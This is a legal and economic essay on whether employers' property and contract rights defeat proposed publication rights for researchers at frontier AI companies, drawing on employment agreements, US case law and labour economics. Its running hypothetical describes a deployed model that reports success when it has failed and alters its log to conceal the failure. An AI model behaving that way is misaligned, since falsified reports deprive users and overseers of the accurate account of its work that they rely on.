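# Property Rights and Freedom of Contract as Objections to Special Publication Rights for AI Researchers

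## What researchers sign and what a publication right would change

A publication right for AI researchers is a legal or contractual power to make research findings public without the employer's consent, possibly after a fixed review period. Proposals for such a right focus on staff at frontier AI companies, the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Much of what is known about how those models fail comes from experiments inside these companies. A chemist at a drug company or an engineer at a car maker has no general power to publish without the employer's consent, so the right would treat AI researchers as a special case. Supporters think the public's stake in the findings justifies this.

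The main objection in principle rests on property and contract. The employer hired the staff, bought the computing power and bore the losses when experiments failed, so the results belong to it, as a machine built in its workshop would. A right to publish them would give its property to competitors for free. The researchers also agreed to keep the work confidential. They are adults with rare skills and other offers, among the best-paid employees anywhere, and they took the money that came with that promise. A law that released them from it would let them keep the money without keeping the work confidential.

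How much of this holds depends on what exactly researchers sign, and "they signed an NDA" is a poor description of it.

### The papers

On joining a company, a researcher typically signs a single agreement to keep its information confidential and assign inventions to it. Every employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, must sign an "Employee Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement". Its main terms are public because they appear in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against an engineer it accused of copying trade secrets shortly before he was to join OpenAI. OpenAI's own staff sign an agreement with almost the same name.

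The "invention assignment" half, or assignment clause, transfers to the employer the inventions and writings an employee produces on the job. Standard forms define these broadly. The form from SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, gives the company whatever an employee devises during working hours or with the company's facilities, materials or information. A sample clause at Law Insider, a library of contract language, treats the work as "made for hire", a term of US copyright law under which the employer counts as the author from the start. The employee also acknowledges that salary is part of the payment for the work, and assigns all rights outright in case it doesn't qualify as made for hire.

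Several US states require an exception to invention-assignment clauses. ELInfoNet's *Confidentiality & Invention-Assignment Agreement* includes a version that lets employees keep an invention they made entirely on their own time, without the company's equipment or confidential information, if it does not relate to the company's business. That last condition removes most of the exception's value for an AI researcher, since a weekend project on language models plainly relates to the business of a company that sells them.

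The other half is the confidentiality clause, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to disclose the employer's non-public information. It covers much more than trade secrets, which are information that has economic value because others do not know it and that the holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI's clause covers ideas, know-how, discoveries and "any other work product of any nature", plus anything else non-public that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. The promise still binds employees after they leave. Employees also agree in advance that even a threatened breach causes the company irreparable injury. A company normally has to show such injury to win an injunction, which can block a paper before publication.

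Publication review is a company's internal process for approving, delaying, editing or blocking papers by its staff. Contracts need no separate clause for it, because the confidentiality clause already requires consent and researchers ask for that consent through review. At xAI, employees may publish confidential information only if their work requires it or an officer expressly authorises it. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff require written consent from the chief operating officer, in a paragraph that sets no deadline or standard for the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

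Some researchers also sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the employer, even when the criticism is true and reveals nothing confidential. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Google employees signed a lifetime version. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, many at DeepMind had to sign it to get the job. OpenAI presented its version to employees when they left. They promised to refrain from "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation. A defamatory statement has to be false, but a disparaging or derogatory one can be accurate, so on its face OpenAI's wording covers true criticism. McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not deny that his company had used such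 agreements, but wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity.

That last phrase refers to the equity grant, the one remaining item. Researchers earn shares, or share-like units, gradually over a vesting schedule. Vested equity is the part they have already earned, and the unvested rest depends on their staying longer. Many companies add a "cliff", an initial period, traditionally a year, in which nothing vests. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December it was dropping the cliff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Its stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per worker across a workforce of about 4,000, according to Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026).

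The units can be hard to turn into cash because a private company's shares do not trade on an exchange. Staff often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their holding. The engineer whom xAI sued had sold about $7 million of stock in two sales that the company arranged in the summer of 2025. A former OpenAI employee now at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in a comment under the post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that chances to sell were intermittent and that OpenAI did not let the employee donate the equity or give it to a colleague.

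An equity grant can affect publication without mentioning it. Under the exit papers of OpenAI, units stop vesting on the last day of work and the unvested ones expire, so anyone who publishes and loses the job over it pays in stock. (OpenAI's leavers also had to sign a release to keep units that had already vested, which is a good deal more unusual.)

### Three powers over one paper

These documents give an employer three distinct powers, and people on both sides of the argument often run them together.

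| Power | Clause that gives it | What the employer can do | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the paper | Assignment clause | Decide who may copy or license the text and who may patent the invention | The same facts in someone's fresh words |
| Controlling the facts | Confidentiality clause, applied through publication review | Keep non-public information inside the company | Information already public |
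| Forbidding criticism | Non-disparagement clause | Object to adverse statements, true ones included | Neutral or favourable statements |

Ownership of a work and the right to talk about it can easily be separated. A professor who signs the copyright in an article over to a journal can still tell people what the article found. GitHub's *Balanced Employee IP Agreement* deals only with who owns and may license the work, and for confidentiality it refers employees to their contracts, the handbook and other policies. Under such terms, an employee could own a piece of code but have to keep secret what the company learned from running it, or be free to talk about code the company owns.

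AI companies' contracts obscure the distinction between owning information and being promised secrecy about it. In the paragraph where departing employees promise secrecy, OpenAI also has them agree that all proprietary information is its "sole and exclusive property", and its examples of such information include policies, staffing and "philosophies". xAI obscures the distinction too, by counting the inventions it owns as confidential information. Such wording can make a broken promise look like theft, which partly explains the force of the claim that the employer simply owns the research.

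The line between secrecy and criticism is finer. The METR employee, in the comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, argued that anyone who criticises a lab based on something they saw inside it has already broken the confidentiality clause, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. That seems right about what a person may say, though breaking the second clause as well can still lead to a second claim for damages. Companies also seem to police secrecy and criticism differently. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that policies on what researchers post online were largely freewheeling, but that OpenAI had just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

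Labs can also put informal pressure on critics, which no change to the contracts would prevent. The METR employee said a lab can become less enthusiastic about a research collaboration, enforce its confidentiality policy more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues.

### An example

Suppose a researcher, Ruth, works on safety testing at a frontier AI company. She earns a high salary and holds vested units worth $2 million and unvested units worth $3 million. These figures are invented but not excessive compared with OpenAI's average. When she joined, she agreed to assignment, confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

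While testing a model that the company already sells, Ruth finds that when it fails a task, it reports success and alters the log to hide the failure. She writes a paper that describes this behaviour, gives the rates she measured in the company's internal tests, and explains the training method she believes is the cause. In the last paragraph, she argues that the company's public statement about the model's safety is wrong. She submits the paper to publication review, and the company refuses permission.

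Different clauses restrict different parts of the paper. The company owns the text, the figures and the test code. The measured rates and the training method are confidential, and the training method is very likely also a trade secret, since rivals would pay to have it. The behaviour is harder to classify. Any customer might discover it by chance, but as long as nobody has, Ruth's knowledge of it is non-public information she gained at work. The closing paragraph is disparagement. If she cut everything else and criticised the safety statement using only public sources, the non-disparagement clause would still apply, although the confidentiality clause would not.

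If Ruth publishes anyway, she risks dismissal, an injunction and a claim for damages. Dismissal would cost her the unvested $3 million even if the company never sued. The terms of the grant determine whether she would keep the vested $2 million.

### What a publication right would do for her

Under a right to publish after a fixed review period, Ruth would send the company her draft, and the company would have, say, sixty days to object to particular passages, file for patents and fix any weakness the paper exposes. After that she could publish without its consent. The hard part is deciding what the company may remove during the review. A definition as broad as xAI's would let it remove most of her paper, but if it could remove nothing, every competitor would get the training method. A workable version would have to list what the company can protect, perhaps training methods and unfixed security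 holes, and leave test results off the list. It would also have to license Ruth to use the text, because the company would still own it.

An immunity would apply after Ruth disclosed. She would still break her promise, but the company would be barred from suing her, from dismissing her, or from both. With protection from suit alone, she could still lose her job and the $3 million. The immunities that employees already have tend to cover only certain subjects or audiences. OpenAI left departing employees free to give information to state and federal agencies, which does not amount to publishing it. A forum comment in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* cited a California statute on the disclosure of conduct that the speaker has reason to believe is unlawful, and added that generic criticism of a company for unsafe research would not normally qualify. Ruth's disclosure might not qualify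 either, because a model that hides its failures may not be unlawful. The METR employee asked for clear protection for staff who report safety concerns, even when the report has to disclose confidential information. That would come closer to Ruth's case, but it would cover her paper only if "report" includes telling the public.

The same comment favoured a milder proposal that would leave every contract clause in place. A lab would mark certain public commitments as "underlined statements", and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which the lab would display alongside them. Ruth could then contest the safety statement, but she could not include the evidence that makes her objection worth reading.

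A ban on particular clauses is the easiest form to write into law, but it may change very little. Google has adopted a voluntary version. It has begun to leave the non-disparagement clause out of new contracts, though not old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Breese reported that an executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. A ban on non-disparagement clauses would let Ruth publish only the closing paragraph of the paper. A ban on confidentiality clauses that cover safety findings, to the extent that they do, would let Ruth publish most of it, but would be hard to distinguish from an immunity.

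Any of these rights could come from a contract or from a statute, and a statute could either let researchers waive the right or forbid them to. The strength of the objection depends on which form the right takes. A company that grants the right voluntarily is exercising its own property rights and freedom of contract, so it has no grounds to object. A waivable statutory right would change the starting point of the negotiation, but the company could include a waiver in the same packet as the assignment clause, and Ruth would probably have signed it on her first day. A non-waivable right stays in force even if the researcher signs a contract giving it up. The objection applies in full to this form because it alone overrides terms that both sides accepted.

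## The argument that research belongs to the employer who pays for it

Blumberg (2025) reports in *What Happened After a Court Ruled That Employers "Own Your Brain"* that corporate employees develop up to 90 percent of patentable inventions, largely because people working alone lack the resources to develop and sell their ideas. Frontier AI research is an extreme case. Before Ruth could find that her company's model hides its failures, the company had to train the model, pay for the chips it runs on, gather the data and hire the colleagues who built the tests. The company pays her the same salary in months when her experiments find nothing. Her equity gives her a share in the company's losses, but she put in none of her own money.

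A right to publish would leave the company with all of those costs and let Ruth decide what happens to the research it paid for. An employer could understandably call that unfair, but it is harder to explain why. The explanation matters because different reasons would give the company a claim to different parts of her paper.

### Labour, incentives and control

One explanation comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who argued that people own their labour, and so come to own the unowned things they mix it with, such as land they clear. Ruth did the testing, but Locke's argument doesn't make her the owner, because she mixed her labour with a model, chips and data that already belonged to someone. A carpenter who repairs a table does not acquire it for the same reason. Locke also counted "the turfs my servant has cut" as his own property, so he evidently thought an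 employer could acquire things through hired workers.

Teamwork weakens Ruth's claim further. Dreyfuss, a legal scholar, writes that the dedicated scientist experimenting in a garage is becoming rare because collaborative production is replacing individual effort. Hundreds of people may have helped build the model Ruth tested. If labour gives title, they all have some, and it is unclear why her wish to publish should override a colleague's wish not to. Estreicher and Yost, in *University IP*, describe the university as the coordinator of a team's production. The description fits a company at least as well, since only the company has a contract with everyone on the team.

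That is a good reason to put a single party in charge, but it isn't really Locke's reason. The company hired people to do the labour, so its title to the research depends on the terms on which it hired them. The property half of the objection therefore rests on the contract half.

The incentive argument does not depend on a theory of labour. Research costs money before it earns any, and copying the result is cheap. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of producing something worth $60 million. The expected return is $12 million, so the company goes ahead. If publication would let competitors take a quarter of the value, the expected return falls to $9 million and the company drops the project. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of US law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, gives this reason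 for protecting trade secrets against former employees. It adds that employers without such protection would have to adopt expensive restrictions on who sees what. Ruth might then have to test a model without learning how her colleagues trained it.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a given publication helps competitors. Ruth's account of the training method would help them a lot. The news that the model hides its failures would hurt the company mostly by informing its customers, and innovation is a weak reason to protect sales that depend on customers not knowing about a defect. An employer could still object, apart from any concern about copying, that if staff may publish bad news from safety tests, the easiest response is to run fewer tests.

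The other economic argument concerns decisions that nobody foresaw. A contract can't specify what to do with every result that research might produce. In papers of 1986 and 1990, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore treated ownership of an asset as the right to make every decision about it that the contract leaves open, which they called residual control. It matters who has this right because, after one side invests, the other can use its power over the result to demand a bigger share, a problem known as hold-up.

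Suppose a company must spend $100 million to get a result that will be worth $160 million if it stays secret and nothing if it is published. A researcher with the power to publish can ask for money in return for silence. If they split the $160 million equally, the company gets $80 million, less than it spent. A company that expects this won't fund the research. If the company decides whether to publish, it keeps the whole $160 million, so it funds the research.

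Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *The Management of Innovation*, applied this reasoning to research to explain common features of researchers' contracts, including trailer clauses, which give employers rights to what employees invent for some time after they leave. Robert Merges, a patent scholar, defended employer ownership in 1999 on the related ground that if each member of a team owned a component, any one of them could hold up the product. The basic prediction that ownership affects both investment and the division of revenue has some experimental support. Kusterer and Schmitz (2017) had 576 participants play the roles of a research unit and its customer, who could each invest to make an innovation more likely and then bargained over the revenue. Ownership changed both the investments and the split.

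The theory does not always favour the side with the money, though. Where the researcher's effort matters most, the researcher should own the result. Aghion and Tirole worried that the customer would keep ownership even then, because a research unit without cash can't buy it. (In the experiment, letting the two sides talk reduced this problem.)

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, model the extra wage a firm must pay to control a scientist's research. A scientist who could earn a wage *R* outside research would accept the same wage to do research if free to choose the approach. A scientist ordered to take a less attractive approach loses satisfaction worth *z*. The firm's chosen approach matches the scientist's preference with probability *α*, so the firm must offer *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. The extra pay is worthwhile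 close to a finished product, when the firm badly needs everyone working on the same task. Early on, when any payoff is remote, it can be better to leave the work to cheaper academics who follow their own interests.

Control in that model means choosing which approach scientists take, and a publication right would not change who does that. Ruth's company could still tell her what to test, but it would no longer decide whether to release the result. Whether she could use this to hold up the company depends on the details of the right. If she could not make a binding promise to stay silent, she would have little to offer in exchange for a payment, and if the company could remove the training method during review, its most valuable secret would never be at risk. The residual-control argument is therefore a strong objection to an unlimited right that researchers can sell back, but it is much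 weaker if the right is narrow and can't be sold.

### What US law gives the employer

US law has no general rule that whoever pays for research owns it. It has separate rules for texts, inventions and secrets, and the rules for texts favor the employer most. Under sections 101 and 201(b) of the Copyright Act, anything an employee prepares within the scope of the job is a work made for hire, which belongs to the employer unless both sides have signed an agreement that says otherwise. The company therefore owned Ruth's paper from the first sentence, and would have owned it even without an assignment clause.

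The default rule for inventions is the reverse. Simmons, comparing the two fields, points out that an invention belongs to the inventor until a written assignment transfers it. The main exception covers people whose job is to invent. In *Standard Parts Co. v. Peck* (1924), an employee named Peck had agreed, for stated pay, to develop a process and machinery for making a particular product, and had then patented his invention. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the employer's argument clearly, finding it "inevitable" that the result belonged to the party "who engaged the services and paid for them".

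Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited this rule in *U.S. v. Dubilier Condenser Corp* (1933). Two government scientists had worked out how to run radio equipment on household current, which was outside their assigned project. The Court confirmed that someone hired to invent must hand over the patent. But an employee not hired to invent keeps the patent, even if he made the invention during paid working hours with the employer's materials. The employer gets only a "shop right", a non-exclusive right to use the invention.

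The case's headnotes also distinguish invention from fruitful research into how natural laws operate, because an inventor has to discover a way to put those laws to use. Ruth has observed how a system behaves but has not devised a process or a machine, so the rule about people hired to invent would not obviously apply to her observation.

*Stanford v. Roche*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011, is even stronger evidence against the idea that paying for research confers title to it. A Stanford researcher had signed an agreement with the university to "agree to assign" his future inventions. He later signed a form at Cetus, a biotechnology company, with the words "do hereby assign", which transferred them immediately. Federal grants had supported the work, and Stanford argued that the statute on federally funded research automatically gave it ownership. The Court held that rights in an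 invention belong first to the inventor, and that neither employment nor public funding transfers them without an assignment. The difference in wording between the two agreements mattered more than who had paid for the research.

Employers learned to draft their contracts accordingly. Graves, who writes on trade-secret law, describes modern assignment contracts as a reversal of the old presumption. They typically take effect automatically and cover inventions the employee has not yet conceived. Even the state statutes that limit these contracts leave a lot to the employer. Under California's, the company can claim ownership on any of six grounds, and the employee bears the burden of proof. Employees who do their research on the job, as Ruth did, have little basis for disputing the employer's ownership.

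Trade secrets follow a rule close to the one in Peck's case. Under section 42 of the American Law Institute's summary, valuable information that an employee produces in assigned duties belongs to the employer, even if it came from the employee's own knowledge and skill. Information developed outside those duties ordinarily belongs to the employee, although the employer may get a shop right if the employee used company time or equipment. The company assigned Ruth to test this model, so if her findings are a trade secret, they belong to the company.

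### How employers came to own research

The idea that research belongs to the employer is newer than it can sound. According to O'Reagan (2018), in *Who owns a scientist's mind?*, a chemist who improved the gunpowder made by the chemical company DuPont when it was founded in 1802 would have owned the patent and could have gone into business with it. Judges of the period often refused to enforce clauses that required inventors to sign over their patents, because they thought such bargains grossly unfair. The presumption that people were entitled to the fruits of their minds, which is much like Locke's view of property, favoured the employee.

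In a 1998 article, the legal historian Catherine Fisk traced the gradual, uneven change in patent law between 1830 and 1930 from a presumption that employees owned their inventions to one that favoured employers. In the 1880s a federal court in Indiana still held, in *Hapgood and Others v. Hewitt*, that paying for a person's time, labour and skill gave the employer no right to that person's patent. Courts also disagreed about secrets. In 1892 a New York court described how the law implied a promise by employees to keep even the secrets they had discovered themselves, but *How Can a Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs?* (Murphy, 2021) quotes an Ohio court that in 1902 thought it a "natural rule of right" that people should benefit from their own discoveries unless they had contracted to sell them. Copyright law also moved in employers' favour when the Copyright Act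 of 1909 counted the employer as the author of work made for hire.

A supporter of publication rights can fairly conclude that employer ownership is a policy, which courts and legislatures adopted and could amend. Being recent doesn't make it a bad policy. It developed alongside the industrial laboratory, where research became expensive and collective, and frontier AI companies resemble those laboratories more than they resemble lone inventors. But O'Reagan's explanation for the change makes it harder to rely on the property argument alone. In his account, judges came to favour employers because they came to favour freedom of contract, and so thought courts should respect scientists' choice to sign their patents away. Businesses also fought for a broad property right in their workers' know-how from the 1950s to the early 1970s, and lost.

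### What happened when employers got stronger rights

If the economic arguments are right, stronger employer ownership should change how companies and researchers behave. The best available test comes from the case of Evan Brown, a Texas programmer who said he had conceived a software idea in 1976, long before he joined DSC Communications. In 1996 he asked DSC to release the idea from his invention agreement. After a year of failed negotiation, DSC fired him and sued. In 2002 a trial court ruled that the idea belonged to the company, by then part of Alcatel, although it was still in Brown's head and he said he had developed it on his own time. He lost his appeal in 2004. He had to disclose the idea in full and pay $332,000 of Alcatel's legal fees.

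Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues (2025), in *The Assignment of Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. Nine states, including California and Washington, had statutes that limited such agreements, so the ruling should have changed little for inventors there. Elsewhere, it gave employers a persuasive precedent. The researchers studied 171,009 patents filed by 183,343 inventors from 2003 to 2006, excluding inventors living in Texas, whose courts had decided the case. For most outcomes, they compared the change after 2004 among inventors in the nine states with the change among inventors elsewhere. They compared inventors at the same employer in the same year, so that a company's overall performance could not explain the difference.

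| Outcome for inventors exposed to the ruling | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Kept the rights to a patent personally | 0.23% less likely |
| Filed a patent with a new employer within a year | 21% less likely |
| Switched employers within five years | 16% less likely |
| Moved to a protected state, among those who moved | 193% more likely |
| Timing of requests to publish a patent application early | 4% sooner |
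| Range of other organisations whose patents they cited | 3% broader |
| Range of other organisations that later cited their patents | 5% broader |

The ruling seems to have had a large effect on mobility but only a small one on openness. About 23 percent of inventors in the 2004 sample switched employers within five years, and exposed inventors were 3.7 percentage points less likely to switch. The US patent office normally publishes applications after eighteen months, but applicants can request earlier publication. Once the researchers accounted for differences between individual inventors, companies were no more likely to make that request after the ruling, though those that did were a little quicker to make it. The citation results suggest that companies became more willing to let staff work on things of use to other firms. Armstrong and colleagues interpret these results as a fall in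 the threat of hold-up, and the results fit that theory.

The mobility figures deserve some caution. The results on switching employers and moving state come only from 2004 and compare exposed inventors with protected ones, without comparing each group before and after the ruling. The protected group includes California, which also refuses to enforce non-compete agreements, and that would make its inventors more mobile regardless of the Texas ruling. The 21 percent figure does use the before-and-after comparison, so it is better evidence that the ruling reduced mobility.

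The main difficulty in applying the study to a publication right is that it measures disclosure by when a company lets the patent office publish an application the company chose to file. It can't show whether stronger ownership led companies to release or bury findings they would rather nobody saw, since its sample contains only successful patents. Armstrong and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to innovations that were never patented, and Ruth's finding would be one of those. The ruling also extended ownership to marginal cases, ideas that employees have in their own time, and nobody disputes that Ruth was at work. So the study supports the claim that employers invest and share differently when they feel secure in what they own, but it doesn't estimate what would happen if researchers could publish safety results.

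### Where ownership stops

Even if the employer's argument is right and the company owns everything the law lets it own, quite a lot of Ruth's paper still doesn't belong to the company.

Copyright doesn't stop anyone from restating a researcher's findings, because section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any idea, process, principle or "discovery" in a work from protection. But copyright can indirectly affect secrecy. Graves argues, relying on a 1994 federal appeals decision, that when an employee owns the copyright in a work and so has the right to publish it, the employer can't also claim the contents as a trade secret. A statute that simply gave researchers the copyright in their papers might therefore let them disclose more than its drafters intended, including training methods.

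A trade secret gives its owner weaker rights than a machine does. The owner of a machine can recover it from anyone who has it. The American Law Institute describes the owner of a trade secret as having no exclusive right to possess or use the information, only protection against people who acquire, use or disclose it wrongfully. A competitor who discovers the same thing independently, or works it out by studying a product on sale, is not liable to the owner. Courts have disagreed for well over a century about whether trade secrets are property at all. The Institute's 1939 summary of the law reported that judges had often rejected the idea and based liability on a general duty of good faith. If that view is right, a researcher who discloses her employer's trade secret without permission has broken a confidence rather than given away property.

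Paying for something doesn't always make it the employer's property. An employer can't claim an employee's general skill, knowledge, training and experience as a trade secret, even when its own investment directly produced them. Ruth's company may have spent millions of dollars developing her ability to catch a model falsifying a log, but she can take that ability to a university or a competitor and use it on other models. She would have to be more careful with her old employer's model. "Using" a secret legally includes relying on it to speed up research, so if she went straight to the flaw she already knew about, the company could say that she was using its secret.

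Murphy would go much further and let departing employees take everything they had created themselves, free of trade-secret claims. He concedes in a footnote that pharmaceutical researchers may be the hardest cases for his proposal, since their employers hire them to innovate and may pay them enough to make up for the rights they assign. That description fits AI researchers at least as well, so a publication right needs a better basis than the claim that Ruth owns the finding because she made it.

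### Whether a dangerous flaw can be a trade secret

The legal threshold for a trade secret is low. The secret only has to give its holder an actual or potential advantage that is "more than trivial." Information about what doesn't work can qualify, such as the knowledge that a technique is unsuitable for commercial use. By this standard, Ruth's finding looks like a trade secret. A rival that learned of it could avoid the training method without spending its own money to discover the flaw. The company spent heavily to find the flaw, and the money a business spends on producing information is evidence of the information's value.

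The opposite answer, that the finding is not a trade secret, depends on the source of its value. If the finding is valuable as know-how, the company would lose its advantage if every rival AI company learned about the altered logs, even if the rivals kept quiet and no customer found out. If that would not trouble the company, it values its customers' ignorance. Trade-secret law exists to protect fair competition and encourage investment in research, and protecting a seller who profits because buyers don't know about a defect serves neither purpose. If customers' ignorance were enough, almost any embarrassing fact about a product would count as a trade secret.

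The test gives different results for different parts of the finding. Rivals would gladly use the explanation of what went wrong in training, even if no customer ever heard of it. They would get some use out of the measured rates, perhaps as a benchmark for their own models. The bare fact that the model hides its failures would help them least, beyond telling them what to look for, and it is the part customers most need. The narrower reading therefore seems better for that bare fact, but the definition is loose enough that a company could argue the other side with a straight face. (The American Law Institute also expects courts to excuse some disclosures that bear on public health or safety, even of real trade secrets.)

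Trade secret law also gives an employer a stronger property claim over a defect the harder the defect is for customers to find, which is roughly the reverse of how a safety rule would work. Information that outsiders can readily get by examining a product on sale is not a trade secret, but information that would take them a lot of time or money to extract can be. The company would therefore have no secret to protect if any customer could spot the altered log by checking it against their own records, but its claim would be stronger if finding the alteration took months of testing.

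In Ruth's case, the property argument justifies much of what the company wants. The company can stop her from distributing its test code or the paper as written, and it can keep the training method secret. A publication right that forced it to disclose the method would take something it paid for and the law recognises as its own. Its claim to the measured rates is arguable. Its claim to the fact that a model already on sale reports success when it has failed is weak, and it does not own her opinion of its safety statement. The company has to rely on what she promised to keep her quiet about that fact and her opinion.

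## The argument that researchers agreed to confidentiality and were paid for it

A promise can bind someone to keep quiet about something nobody owns, as when a guest promises not to mention her host's illness. So the company only has to show that Ruth agreed to say nothing about the fact that its model alters logs, or about her opinion of its safety statement, and that a court should hold her to the agreement. It doesn't have to show that it owns that fact or her opinion. Defenders of freedom of contract think a court should hold her to the agreement, though they disagree about why.

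### Why agreements should bind

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people hold things justly and exchange them voluntarily, the result is just, however unequal it is. A state that wanted some other result would have to keep forbidding "capitalist acts between consenting adults", and agreeing to confidentiality in return for a salary is one of those acts. Nozick also had an answer to the complaint that Ruth had no real choice because every frontier company wants the same promise. He argued that other people's decisions always limit a person's options, and that a choice among the remaining options is still voluntary if those people acted within their rights. On this view, Ruth chose voluntarily if each company had a right to turn away people who won't keep its secrets, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't.

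Mack (1981), in *In Defense of ‘Unbridled’ Freedom of Contract*, defended a similar view. He considered four objections that seem to start from individual freedom itself, and rejected each because it misunderstood freedom or relied on a goal for society as a whole. Anyone who argues that the public would gain from Ruth's paper is appealing to such a goal, and for Mack the size of the gain would make no difference. His view gives employers a very strong defence, but it is hard to accept in full because it would protect a promise of silence about almost any danger that doesn't violate someone's rights.

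Charles Fried (2015), in *Contract as Promise*, first published in the early 1980s, bases contract law on the morality of promising. Suffolk University's *Contract as Promise at 30* quotes his summary that "the parties are bound to their contract because they have chosen to be". His promise principle holds that people may "impose on themselves obligations where none existed before". Ruth had no duty to keep the company's failures quiet until she took one on. Promising is a shared convention that gives other people moral grounds to expect something from us, and Fried thinks it is wrong to use the convention to get what we want and then ignore it.

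Some legal scholars think that when courts appear to enforce promises, they are often compensating people who lost something by relying on those promises. Under that theory, the company's claim depends on what it did because of Ruth's promise, such as letting her see the training method. If it would have done the same without her promise, its claim is weak. Under Fried's theory, she owes the company silence because she promised it, even if the company would have acted the same without her promise.

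But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* explains, the law requires a bargain as well as a promise to form a contract, with each side giving its promise or performance in exchange for the other's. The company gave Ruth salary and equity in exchange for her work and all her promises together, and the contract doesn't specify how much of that pay was for keeping quiet.

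Fried's critics point out that the law already subjects some contracts, including employment and insurance, to rules that have little to do with what the parties agreed. Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller made the related complaint that his theory missed the role of different types of contract, a point Fried later took up. If employment is a type of contract with some fixed terms, such as a minimum wage, a publication right could be another. Fried's general answer to arguments from changing practice is that the validity of a moral principle "does not depend on fashion or favor". He is right that existing exceptions don't justify a new one, but they do show that a publication right would depart less from existing employment law than the principle alone suggests.

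Richard Epstein, a law professor, relied more on consequences. *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (Epstein 1984) defends the arrangement under which either side may end a job at any time and for any reason. Epstein judged it by its fairness, its effect on people's welfare or wealth, and how it distributes gains. He thought the first two tests strongly supported it, and that the third did too if it supported either side. An immunity that stopped the company from dismissing Ruth for publishing would be an exception to this arrangement, so anyone defending the immunity would have to answer the same arguments.

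Epstein's most useful point for employers is that he measured a contract's benefits when the parties make it, rather than once they are in a dispute. When Ruth promised confidentiality, she accepted a small risk of having to keep something important secret, and the company was paying her to accept it. The promise seems like a terrible deal once she discovers the altered logs, but that was the risk she had accepted. Her position is a bit like that of an insurer, which can't collect premiums for years and then refuse to pay when the house burns down.

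In a 1975 article, Epstein applied similar reasoning to unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a court rewrite an unfair agreement or refuse to enforce it. He accepted the doctrine as a way to catch fraud, duress and incompetence that would be hard to prove directly, but he opposed using it to strike out terms merely because a judge thought them too harsh. By that standard, Ruth could escape her confidentiality clause if the company had lied to her about what it covered, but not because it was broad and one-sided.

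### Experts with other offers

If consent counts for anything in employment, Ruth's should count. Objections to freedom of contract usually involve someone who couldn't understand the contract, had no other job to go to, or urgently needed the money, and none of these applies to her. She can afford a lawyer, and Curi reported that the best researchers in her field are so scarce that they have "enormous leverage" over their employers. Ordinary staff may have much less, especially over terms that a company introduces after hiring them. A university would probably have let Ruth publish, though for a lower salary.

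This is why defenders call an imposed right paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. Epstein's version of the complaint, made at a talk covered in UPI's *Quest for the libertarian middle ground* (2002), is that "we don't know enough about what people want" to tell them what terms they ought to have. A researcher with a sick parent, or one who finds writing papers tedious, might reasonably prefer the money. Epstein also argued there that economic transactions should be as free from government restrictions as speech is under the First Amendment. A defender would see no conflict in applying this to a promise not to speak, although it sounds awkward, because people value a freedom less if they may not trade it.

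Losing the power to make a binding promise can also hurt the researcher the law is meant to protect. If a company can't rely on Ruth to keep its secrets, it might restrict what she sees or hire someone in a country where the promise would be enforceable. She would then have much less to publish, even with an unconditional right to do so.

The charge of paternalism, however, applies to a law meant to save researchers from bad bargains, not to one meant to inform customers, even if the second law lowers researchers' salaries. A ban on selling cars with faulty brakes, for example, isn't paternalistic towards car makers. Defenders of confidentiality agreements can still make the separate objection that a law to inform customers burdens researchers and their employers for other people's benefit.

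### What silence should cost

The claim that researchers "were paid for it" depends on a concept from labour economics, the compensating differential. This is extra pay that makes up for something unpleasant about a job, such as danger, or for the lack of something people want. If researchers want to publish, a company that forbids it should have to pay them more than an otherwise identical company that allows it.

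Suppose a researcher values the freedom to publish at *v* dollars a year. One company offers a salary *s* and forbids publishing, and another offers a lower salary *p* and allows it. She takes the first job if *s* − *p* is greater than *v*. Researchers value publishing differently, so competition pushes the gap in salaries towards the highest *v* among those the secretive companies need to hire. Anyone they hire who values publishing less gets more than enough to make up for losing it.

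Suppose that letting this researcher publish would cost the company $80,000 a year in lost advantage, while she values publishing at $50,000. The company can pay her $200,000 to stay silent or $150,000 with freedom to publish. It chooses silence, because that costs an extra $50,000 in salary and saves $80,000. If a law then forced the company to let her publish, it could pay her only $120,000 without being worse off than before. Including the $50,000 she thinks publishing is worth, the job would be worth $170,000 to her, which is $30,000 less than before. A higher salary could shift some or all of that loss to the company but wouldn't reduce the total.

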